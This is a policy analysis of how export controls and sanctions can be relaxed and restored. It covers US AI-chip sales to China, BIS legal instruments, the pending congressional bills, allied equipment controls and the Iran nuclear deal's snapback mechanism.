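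In early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes that figure to two people familiar with the matter. It also reports that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and that small quantities had entered China by indirect routes. If five companies got 10,000 each, direct deliveries came to about 6% of the 850,000 that CNAS thought the cap would allow.

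Nvidia's accounts don't fit the Hong Kong figure very well. In the quarter to 25 October, the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the sources may have had the number wrong. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped these shipments, but did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

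By December, the American cap had probably not prevented any deliveries, because China's own import restrictions were much tighter. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, which may be why so many chips were in Hong Kong.

Meanwhile, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card weak enough to comply with American export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The H200 rule does not cap sales of cards like this. GAO's complaint about linked computers also applies to them, although graphics cards are better suited to running models than to training large ones.

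### Fixed and sliding ceilings over three years

A sliding ceiling can follow either American or Chinese chips, and the choice makes a big difference.

Suppose the best American chip has a TPP of 40,000, the best Chinese chip has a TPP of 12,000, and both figures grow by 50% a year. The table compares a fixed ceiling of 20,000 with two sliding ceilings, one set at half the TPP of the best American chip and the other at 10% above that of the best Chinese chip. All the figures are invented.

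| Year | Best American chip | Best Chinese chip | Fixed ceiling | Ceiling tied to American chips | Ceiling tied to Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 13,200 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 19,800 |
| 3 | 90,000 | 27,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 29,700 |

Under the fixed ceiling, the best American chip goes from twice to four and a half times as fast as the best chip China can import. But by the third year, Chinese factories make a chip faster than any that American firms can sell there. According to Rhodium Group, the Trump administration objects that fixed limits hand the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as it can match the permitted chip. This objection is weaker if Huawei can make only a small number of its best chips, since Chinese firms would still be short of compute and the ceiling would still keep better American chips from them.

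If controls on chipmaking equipment work and Chinese chips stay at 12,000, the ceiling tied to Chinese chips stays at 13,200, while the one tied to American chips still rises to 45,000, almost four times the level of China's own chips. A ceiling that lags the American frontier therefore concedes the most when China's industry is doing worst, and a sender that wants to protect its lead should avoid it. Tying the ceiling to Chinese chips avoids that problem, but it encourages Beijing to fund better chips and requires a reliable measure of what Chinese factories can produce in quantity. Forecasts for Huawei have differed by a factor of two or more.

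### Does the H200 formula expand by itself?

McGuire worries most about the precedent. He calculates that if BIS applied the same formula to the next generation of chips in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of Nvidia's GB300s, half the number sold in America. That would raise the compute China installs that year by more than 1,000% compared with Chinese chips alone. A cap tied to American sales rises with every successful product, regardless of what China does with the chips.

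The best reply is that the existing rule can't do this. It covers only chips that were already on sale in January 2026 and fall below the performance ceiling, which Blackwell chips exceed. American purchases of the H200 have also levelled off as buyers move to newer models, so half of the cumulative total is now nearly fixed. CNAS, which opposes the sales, accepts that the American lead will widen if exports stay fixed while American compute keeps tripling each year. McGuire concedes that the rule doesn't explicitly create a sliding scale.

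This answers the claim that the formula expands automatically, but not the worry about precedent, which the MTOPS limits suggest is reasonable. Those limits had no automatic formula either. Each increase needed a new decision, and most needed a report to Congress, yet presidents raised the limit five times in under three years. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the H200 rule, a bureau statement quoted its head as saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", which is close to the reasoning of the 1990s. A sender that wanted a firmer limit could require evidence about the target's conduct, as well as about the market, before extending the formula to another generation.

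A more serious problem for reversibility is that the H200 cap made nearly the whole allowance available on the first day. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that exporters count sales of each model since its launch. Most American sales had already happened by January 2026. If Beijing had been willing, Chinese companies could have taken all 850,000 chips as fast as Nvidia could deliver them, leaving Washington with nothing to withhold. If BIS had instead released the chips in equal quarterly amounts over three years, about 71,000 a quarter, a breakdown in relations after one year would have left China with about 283,000 chips and the United States able to withhold the other two-thirds.

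## Who can suspend, restore or repeal a control

Withholding or releasing the rest of a quarterly H200 allowance requires a legal act by someone authorized to take it. In the United States, BIS can do most of this alone and within days. It can loosen a control in several ways, which differ most in what happens if no one takes further action.

### Seven legal instruments

| Instrument | Who acts | How fast | If nobody acts again |
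|---|---|---|---|
| New review policy | BIS | Days to weeks | The policy stays, and officials go on deciding each application |
| Licence condition | BIS, when it grants the licence | As long as the licence takes, often months | The condition lasts until the licence expires |
| Stay with an end date | BIS | Days | The control returns |
| Non-enforcement notice | BIS | The same day | The rule stays on the books, and exporters guess |
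| Waiver | The president or an official whom a statute names | Days, once they have made the required findings | The control returns when the waiver runs out |
| Repeal | BIS for a rule, Congress for a statute | Days for a rule, months or years for a statute | The control stays off |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months or years | The law stays in force unless it has an end date |

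BIS can restore a control quickly without issuing a rule. In April 2025, it stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by sending the company a letter.

BIS can act this quickly because of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind nearly all its controls on chips. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and wait before the final version takes effect. The act exempts export controls from all three steps. It lets BIS require licences for exports, onward shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, and keep lists of foreign organisations it considers a threat. BIS may also take any other action needed to carry out the act, unless the law prohibits it.

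### The Affiliates Rule

BIS restricts sales to the organisations on its blacklists, but until September 2025 the restrictions usually did not apply to subsidiaries that were not themselves listed. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30% of a chip trader and another owns 25%, the rule covers the trader. Where the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

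The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and applied for six weeks. On 1 November, after the Busan summit, the White House announced that it would suspend the rule for a year from 10 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the formal stay on 12 November, two days after the suspension began. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), filed four days before the stay ran out, prolonged it to 10 January 2027.

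The rule will return in January unless BIS acts again. Nobody will have to defend the 50% threshold again or persuade other departments to sign a new text, so a stay with an end date works well for a control that a government expects to need again. But extending the stay again would be almost as easy as letting it expire. The November notice gives no reason for the current extension and sets no condition for another. By contrast, presidents who wanted to raise the computer-speed limits of the 1990s had to send Congress a report and wait.

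The stay also relaxed controls more than the deal with China required. Paul, Weiss understood that it would suspend the whole rule, for affiliates of listed companies from every country. A listed Russian company's subsidiary therefore benefits from a deal about Chinese minerals. BIS could have limited the stay to companies with Chinese owners, though a trader with both Chinese and Russian owners would have been hard to classify.

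When the rule returns in January, companies will have no grace period unless BIS issues another temporary licence. The previous one, a narrow licence meant to ease companies into the new requirements, expired on 28 November 2025, while the rule was suspended. Paul, Weiss advised companies to use the suspension to build and test their systems for tracing ownership.

The notice is inconsistent about whether the suspension includes 10 January. Its summary extends the suspension "through" that date, while the operative part stays the rule "until" then. Because 10 January is a Sunday, the inconsistency should have little practical effect.

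### China's matching suspensions

Beijing suspended several of its own measures under the same truce, and in November it also extended those suspensions. The Chinese measures in the table come from Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) and *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), and from People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses.

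| Measure | Effect when in force | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | Extends blacklists to companies that listed parties own | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese export controls on 16 American entities | Ban sales of dual-use goods to them | About 10 January |
| Chinese "unreliable entity" measures on 11 American entities | Ban them from trade with China and new investment there | About 10 January |
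| Chinese minerals ban | Bars most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightens checks on graphite | 27 January 2027 |

China also extended its pause on the rare-earth controls of October 2025 by two months.

The minerals ban would therefore return 17 days after the Affiliates Rule does. If the January talks fail, Washington has to decide first, and Beijing can see what it does before deciding about gallium. The same gap mattered in November. When Washington announced the remote-access rule, it had already extended its own stay, and China's minerals suspension still had 11 days to run.

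The drawback of this order for Washington is that it has to renew its concession without knowing whether China will renew its minerals concession. Staggered dates are still probably safer than a single deadline. When everything expires on one day, a week of bad relations can end the whole truce, and neither government can see what the other has done before deciding whether to renew.

The Chinese suspensions also don't fully lift the restrictions. Chinese companies must still apply for permission to sell dual-use goods to the 16 entities or do business with the 11, and officials approve the applications that meet their requirements. In effect, Beijing has moved from a ban to case-by-case review, much as BIS did with the H200. Beijing can slow approvals in February without ending a suspension or announcing anything.

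### The Diffusion Rule's long non-enforcement

BIS acted less formally with the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced the rule's "rescission" in a press release, but it only stopped enforcing the new requirements and left the text in the regulations until November 2026.

In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule set up a new worldwide licensing system. For the most powerful chips, it also moved the 2023 licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies abroad from the section on end users to the section that set up the new system. Four months later BIS told exporters to disregard that system. This might have been harmless if the rule had contained only new requirements.

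In the summer of 2025, an American firm planning to ship servers with the best chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would have faced an unclear licence requirement. The only provision that still required a licence for those chips was part of a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce. A careful lawyer would probably have advised the firm to apply for a licence, though another could have argued for shipping without one.

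The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement, that the 2023 duty had applied all along. BIS let genuine data-centre operators that were otherwise following the rules keep using chips they already had, "until further notice". It also pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig read as a possible sign of tougher enforcement. The firm thought confusion across the industry could have led companies to break the rule unintentionally.

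So the notice gave exporters no legal certainty, and careless ones could use it as an excuse. BIS could have avoided this in May 2025 with a short rule repealing the worldwide system and restoring the 2023 duty. The rule needed no public consultation, so most of the work would have been drafting it. Perhaps the administration expected to publish a full replacement within weeks and saw no point in issuing a separate rule first.

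### What Congress has left to the president

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer, writes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that Congress has passed four comprehensive laws on dual-use exports since 1949, each leaving the detailed decisions to the executive. He sees little merit in the claim that new limits would invade the president's foreign-affairs powers, because the president's authority over these exports comes from Congress.

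Under the 2018 act, Congress can hold hearings and demand documents about a relaxation it dislikes, but it must pass a new law to reverse one. In 1998, for example, worried that technology was leaking to China, it classed commercial satellites as military goods and moved control of them from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department. Presidents did not regain the authority to reverse that change until early 2013.

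### What the AI Overwatch Act would add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) is Congress's main attempt to take back some of this power over chips. The version Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025 was mostly procedural. It would require BIS to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing an advanced chip for China or five other countries, and Congress could use a fast-track vote to block the sale. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a tougher version 42 to 2. That version would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

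The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (April 2026) divides data-centre chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every application for a *restricted* chip. A chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, the same threshold BIS used in its H200 rule. A chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is also restricted if its TPP is at least 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. Nvidia therefore could not design a new chip to fall just under the higher threshold, as it did with the H20.

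Older chips below the higher limit, including the H200, would be *covered* chips, which BIS could still license after notifying Congress. If Nvidia wanted to sell H200s to Tencent, BIS would send the congressional committees the application with the quantity, the buyer and the proposed conditions. It would have to certify that the government had no information that Tencent supports China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly, and that the sale would not reduce American supply or the American lead in total computing power. Then it would wait 30 days, or 60 in the summer.

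The certificates would probably stop more sales than the vote. Khawam notes that the Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, so it is hard to see how BIS could sign the certificate about military support, yet BIS has approved sales to Tencent under the present rule. Any large sale reduces the American lead in computing power a little, so if officials took the certificate about that lead literally, they could approve almost nothing.

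The April text would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". BIS could not change the technical limits until two years after that. The bill excludes chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. That exclusion could cover the RTX Pro 5500 cards that Chinese internet companies have ordered in bulk, since Nvidia would presumably argue that a graphics card is not a data-centre chip.

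Senators then softened the bill so they could attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. *Tech* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported in July that the new version cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. In his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks presents the bill as writing Trump's own policy into law. David Sacks had taken a different view in January, when he replied "Correct" to a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority.

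China's embassy in Washington objected to this bill and two others in the same package. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the embassy's spokesman telling the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies".

On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee chairman gave the last agreement needed to include the three bills in the defence bill. Faisal reports that the package would also address Chinese firms' use of chips in overseas data centres. None of it had become law by 8 December. A year earlier, the White House and Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar bill, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill after the Senate had passed it.

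### Arguments over tying the president's hands

Supporters of the bill want to stop presidents from trading away a security control for something unrelated. Their best example is the decision to allow H20 chip sales to China. A 30-day notice requirement would have forced the administration to justify that decision to Congress before the sales began. A ban can also help a president in negotiations. If Beijing asks for Blackwell chips in exchange for rare earths, the president can answer that Congress has forbidden the sale, so Beijing has less reason to cut off rare earths to get the chips.

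The vote itself would be a weak check. Congress borrowed the procedure from its reviews of arms sales, which date from the 1970s. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions to block an arms sale, none of which succeeded, because the president can veto them. Congress has more influence before the formal notice. The State Department shows proposed sales to the committees in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days ahead, and generally holds a sale back if a senior member objects. This arrangement depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the administration ignored a hold and went ahead with $8 billion of arms for Israel. Khawam doubts that the same goodwill would exist for chips, because the bill is meant to constrain an administration that opposes it.

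He also argues against the outright ban. A statute reflects the threat as Congress saw it when it passed the law, and it can stay in force long after the reasons for it have gone, as the satellite law did. He would put the best chips through notice and review as well, so an administration could quietly drop a sale if it learned that Congress objected.

Opponents of restrictions on chip sales also argue more broadly that a president who can't offer relief can't trade it for concessions. Under the bill, this is true of Blackwell chips, although he could still offer H200s. If Beijing agreed six months into the ban to let inspectors into its large data centres, that would be the kind of verified act for which the country imposing a control ought to relax it. The president would need approval from Congress before he could offer any Blackwells in return.

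The end date creates the opposite problem. If the 18 months began at the end of 2026, the ban would expire in mid-2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. It would expire even if China had spent the time moving chips into military laboratories. BIS could still refuse licences after that, but it would no longer have to.

The bill's review procedure suits a reversible control better than its ban does, because it slows loosening but lets BIS tighten controls the same day. The ban would fit better if BIS could license a limited number of better chips after inspectors had confirmed that China had met specific commitments and Congress's 30-day review had ended.

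### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

US laws and rules bind only the exporters that the United States can reach. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies dealt with this through CoCom, a committee that met in Paris from 1950 and included Japan and most of NATO. It loosened some controls on China in the 1980s. CoCom was not based on a treaty, but its members decided by consensus, so a single government could block a change to the list of controlled goods or another member's request for an exception to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union.

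When every member must agree to a change, the rule favours those who prefer the status quo. Under CoCom that was usually the United States, which could keep a control in place by refusing to agree to its removal. But once a control had been lifted because relations had improved, any member with valuable Soviet trade could have used the same rule to stop the United States from restoring it.

Companies also sometimes violated restrictions that their governments had agreed to. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools and controls for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale didn't come to light until 1987.

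CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. This group of about 40 countries keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods, but each government decides for itself what to license, and none can veto another's sale. Changes to the lists need consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions meant to hurt it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its partners have increasingly agreed on new controls among themselves and adopted them separately.

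A Wassenaar-style list is poorly suited to controls that may need to be restored, because once members remove an item, any one of them can block its return. Members could avoid this by agreeing, when they relax a control, that it will return on a set date unless they all vote to extend the relief. The Iran nuclear deal used a similar default so that a veto at the United Nations could not block the return of sanctions.

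### Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The United States most needs its allies' help in controlling chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in several other kinds of tool. The Dutch government has never licensed ASML's most advanced machines for export to China. But when the United States restricted exports of its own equipment in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands still allowed sales of many other advanced machines. Japan's new controls took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, nine and eleven months after the American ones.

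Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy machines, and in the third quarter of 2023 they accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales. Restoring a relaxed control would risk a similar delay, because the Dutch and Japanese governments would have to act under their own laws and would want to know what had changed.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give American officials 150 days to reach agreement with allies on export controls against China. Allies would be asked to ban sales of certain equipment to China, except to existing foreign-owned plants there, and to cut off supplies to particular Chinese factories. Senator Ricketts's office (2026) says these include every factory of five companies, among them Huawei and SMIC. If an ally had not adopted equivalent controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have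 to impose American ones on that ally's companies.

To reach them, the bill defines American technology very broadly. It would cover a foreign machine with any American content, or one containing chips presumably made with American tools. ASML's machines would qualify because the company makes their light sources in San Diego.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. An ally could therefore have 240 days before American controls applied. That is only slightly less time than Japan took in 2022–23, and Chinese buyers would know the date. The bill requires officials who ask for the extension, though, to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

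The MATCH Act also contains a snapback, though it is aimed at allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. If an ally adopts equivalent controls, the Commerce Department may lift the American ones on that ally's companies. If the ally later weakens its controls, the department must reimpose the American ones within 60 days of finding out. This requirement applies regardless of China's conduct, so the department would have to reimpose controls on Dutch companies even if the Dutch government had loosened its rules because China had accepted inspections.

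The bill describes a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment", but allies have focused mainly on its deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that in November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. The European Union's trade commissioner has said that allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation. About a fifth of ASML's revenue comes from China, and the Dutch government maintains that the Netherlands decides what Dutch companies export.

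Negotiators have already softened one part of the bill. According to Faisal, it would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas earlier drafts would have banned the work. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego calls the bill too broad and says it may be dropped from the defence bill until Congress has amended it. The Dutch trade minister planned to be in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the proposed restrictions.

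### Restoring a control without the allies

Whether the United States can restore a control alone depends on the control. It mostly can for AI chips, because the foreign direct product rule applies to Nvidia's suppliers in Taiwan. If it stops Nvidia's sales, no Dutch or Japanese company can supply an equivalent chip, and the main replacement comes from Huawei, which no US ally controls.

Equipment is different. Suppose American firms supply half of what China buys of some tool, and foreign rivals can replace four-fifths of whatever the Americans stop selling. If the United States restores its control alone, China's supply falls by

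0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 10%

while the American firms lose all their Chinese sales of that tool. For advanced lithography, where American companies make no complete machines, an American ban on American exports would cut off parts and nothing else. Washington would have to use its reach over foreign companies, as the MATCH Act proposes.

Washington already has much of that reach under the 2018 act, and ASML would find it hard to resist a threat to cut off its American parts and software. But each time Washington forced a control on its allies, lifted it after a deal with Beijing and then reimposed it, Dutch and Japanese firms would have more reason to design American parts out of their machines. They would also have watched American companies profit from the thaw. The Dutch could already ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers while BIS licenses H200 sales to Tencent.

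Controls on chips are easier to restore than controls on chipmaking equipment, which is a reason to relax them first when relations improve. The United States can stop the next shipment of chips by itself, in a day. Before loosening equipment controls, it would need a written agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on the conditions for restoring them, and all three governments would have to be willing to carry out that agreement while their own companies were selling the machines.

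## Automatic restoration in the Iran nuclear deal

If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan relaxed their controls on chipmaking equipment together, each would want to be sure that the others couldn't later block the controls from being restored. The governments that negotiated Iran's nuclear deal in 2015 faced a harder version of this problem, because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions at the United Nations. The negotiators agreed that the old sanctions would come back unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The sanctions came back this way in September 2025. But Iran has not returned to the deal's limits, and Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are in force.

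### The 2015 bargain

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was between Iran and six powers: the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others agreed to lift their nuclear-related sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorses the deal and contains its full text. All 15 members voted for it, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records.

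Most of the limits concerned enrichment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Spinning uranium as a gas in centrifuges raises that share, to 3–5% for most power stations and about 90% for weapons. Iran agreed to go no higher than 3.67% for 15 years, and to keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas. A molecule of the gas weighs 352 units, of which the uranium atom makes up 238, so the cap came to

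300 × 238 / 352 ≈ 203 kg of uranium

which is how inspectors report it.

The deal limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model for ten years. Iran had to store its other centrifuges where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could monitor them. It also had to sell its surplus enriched uranium abroad or dilute it, and in December 2015 it shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia.

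The main relief began on 16 January 2016, "Implementation Day" (United Nations, 2018), once the IAEA had confirmed these steps. Further relief was due eight and ten years after the deal took effect on 18 October 2015.

| Sanctions | January 2016 | October 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Earlier resolutions end; temporary limits on arms, missiles and nuclear purchases replace them | Missile limits end | Everything ends, including the snapback |
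| European Union | Most economic and financial sanctions end or go into suspension | Most remaining nuclear-related sanctions end, as do the suspended ones | The rest end |
| American, on foreign companies | Waivers switch off the nuclear-related ones; several executive orders end | The administration asks Congress to repeal the waived ones | No further step |
| American, on American companies | Most stay, with exceptions for aircraft sales, carpets and food | Stay | Stay |

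The arms limits were due to end earlier, in October 2020. American sanctions over terrorism and human rights were outside the deal.

A US president could act alone to reverse the American sanctions relief, by letting the waivers lapse and issuing new orders. The UN sanctions were harder to restore, so the drafters designed the snapback for them. The resolution describes the UN measures as "terminated", but they were closer to suspended, since they could return without a new decision.

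### How the snapback turns the veto round

A Security Council resolution needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, Britain, France, Russia or China. If the UN sanctions had simply ended, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to bring them back. Resolution 2231 set up a different procedure:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another.
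2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to *continue* the relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If the resolution passes, the relief continues. If the Council has not adopted it by the end of the thirtieth day, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

The complaining government can stop the process by telling the Council that the problem has been solved.

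A veto can only stop a resolution from passing. Normally that helps the target's supporters, because sanctions require a resolution. Under the Iran deal, a resolution was needed to continue the sanctions relief, so any one of the United States, Britain and France could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this.

The complaining government also didn't have to prove anything. It only had to believe that the breach was serious, so the trigger was an official's certification, which is a fast but weak method.

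A government with a complaint was supposed to try the deal's own dispute procedure first.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission of all the participants | 15 | 15 |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once | 15 | 30 |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 | 35 |
| Security Council | 30 | 65 |

The participants could extend the early stages by consensus. Iran could bring complaints too, but it would gain nothing by asking the Council to restore sanctions on itself, so its real remedy was to stop complying. The deal records Iran's statement that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Iran could break the deal a little at a time, but the UN sanctions could only return all together.

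Under the resolution, restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts signed before the sanctions returned, provided that the work was consistent with the deal, the resolution itself and the previous resolutions. The last condition removed much of this protection, because the previous resolutions were the ones that would return. A company could not safely rely on the clause if its contract was for something those resolutions banned.

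The arrangement, including the snapback, was due to expire on 18 October 2025. After that, restoring UN sanctions would have required an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto. But a participant that used the snapback before that date would cancel the expiry and restore the old sanctions with no end date.

### The American exit of 2018

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and restore the sanctions it had waived. Iran was keeping to the enrichment limits at the time and held 124 kg of enriched uranium, below the cap of 203 kg. The United States did not use the dispute procedure or notify the Security Council, because it could restore its own sanctions without doing either.

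Foreign companies had 90 days, until 6 August, to wind down business in areas such as gold, cars and aircraft. They had 180 days, until 4 November, for oil, shipping and most banking. Companies that continued after these deadlines risked losing access to the American market. Airbus had delivered three of the 100 aircraft that Iran Air had ordered, and it could not deliver the rest because they contained American parts. The contract clause in Resolution 2231 did not protect foreign companies because it covered only UN sanctions.

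Iran stayed within the stockpile cap for another year. Its stock was 174 kg in May 2019, when it announced it would begin to exceed the deal's limits, citing its stated right to stop complying. In July it passed both the stockpile cap and the 3.67% enrichment limit. It took further steps about every 60 days, none dramatic enough for the Europeans to end the deal. By May 2020 Iran had 1,572 kg.

The American sanctions came back on schedule, and the limits on Iran were gone within about 14 months. Defenders of the American exit argued that the limits were temporary anyway. The centrifuge limit would have ended in January 2026, but the limits on enrichment and the stockpile would have lasted until January 2031.

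### The failed attempt of 2020

In August 2020, two months before the UN arms limits on Iran were due to expire, the United States proposed a resolution to extend them. Only the Dominican Republic joined it in voting yes. On 20 August the United States correctly notified the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance, which started the 30-day clock.

In a legal memorandum that the United Nations (2020) circulated, American officials argued that the United States was still a "participant" two years after leaving the deal. Resolution 2231 names the United States in its list of participants. The officials said that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change a right that a binding resolution had given the country.

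This reading of the text is defensible, but 13 of the Council's 15 members objected to it, including Britain and France. Many pointed out that the United States had itself announced the end of its participation. The Council's president declined to act on the notification, so the Council never held the vote that the resolution requires.

On 19 September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned. Other governments did not treat them as restored, the arms limits expired in October, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The reversed default prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions' return, but they could return only if other governments accepted that a valid complaint had started the countdown, and the resolution did not specify who would settle a dispute about that.

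### The European trigger of 2025

The Biden administration tried to revive the deal, but Iran rejected a draft in 2022, according to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*. The year before, Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60%, a level at which most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done. By late 2024, USIP reports, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two weeks or less, though building a usable weapon would have taken months or longer.

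Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency stopped its inspection work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

On 28 August Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council. They offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its uranium enriched to 60% and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but the three European countries judged the agreement insufficient.

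The Council voted on 19 September on a resolution to continue sanctions relief. Four members supported it (Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria), nine opposed it and two abstained. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months, but the proposal failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time (midnight GMT).

The resolution received only four votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the Western vetoes. The reversed default still decided the result. If the nine governments that voted against the resolution had instead been voting for new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China would have vetoed the sanctions.

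Opponents of the return again raised a legal objection. They argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), that the process had to begin with the deal's dispute procedure. The Europeans said they had opened that procedure in January 2020, when they complained about Iran's breaches. This time the Council's president put the resolution to a vote, so the 30-day period ran to its end.

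The IAEA's estimates of Iran's enriched uranium before and after each test are as follows.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| American exit, May 2018 | 124 kg (May 2018) | 174 kg (May 2019), then 1,572 kg (May 2020) |
| Failed attempt, August–September 2020 | 2,105 kg (August 2020) | 2,443 kg (November 2020) |
| European trigger, August–September 2025 | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% (June 2025) | Unknown |

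Iran's last known stockpile of enriched uranium was about 49 times the deal's cap. The IAEA's head told the Associated Press in 2025 that the portion enriched to 60% could alone be enough for as many as ten bombs. The stockpile grew at roughly the same pace after the 2020 attempt to restore sanctions as before it, as one would expect, since nothing had changed.

### Sanctions without compliance

The restored UN resolutions are legally stricter than the deal was. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%, while the resolutions require it to suspend enrichment altogether. They also freeze Iranian assets abroad, bar arms deals and penalise missile development, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026).

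Nobody can check whether Iran has suspended anything. In November 2025, six weeks after the sanctions returned, the Associated Press (2025) reported that the IAEA still could not verify Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium. On 20 November, the agency's board passed a resolution pressing Iran for access and an account of its stockpile. Iran responded by cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

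The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader and striking some nuclear sites. By November the IAEA had inspected only the Bushehr power station since the June 2025 war, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran told the agency it would not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

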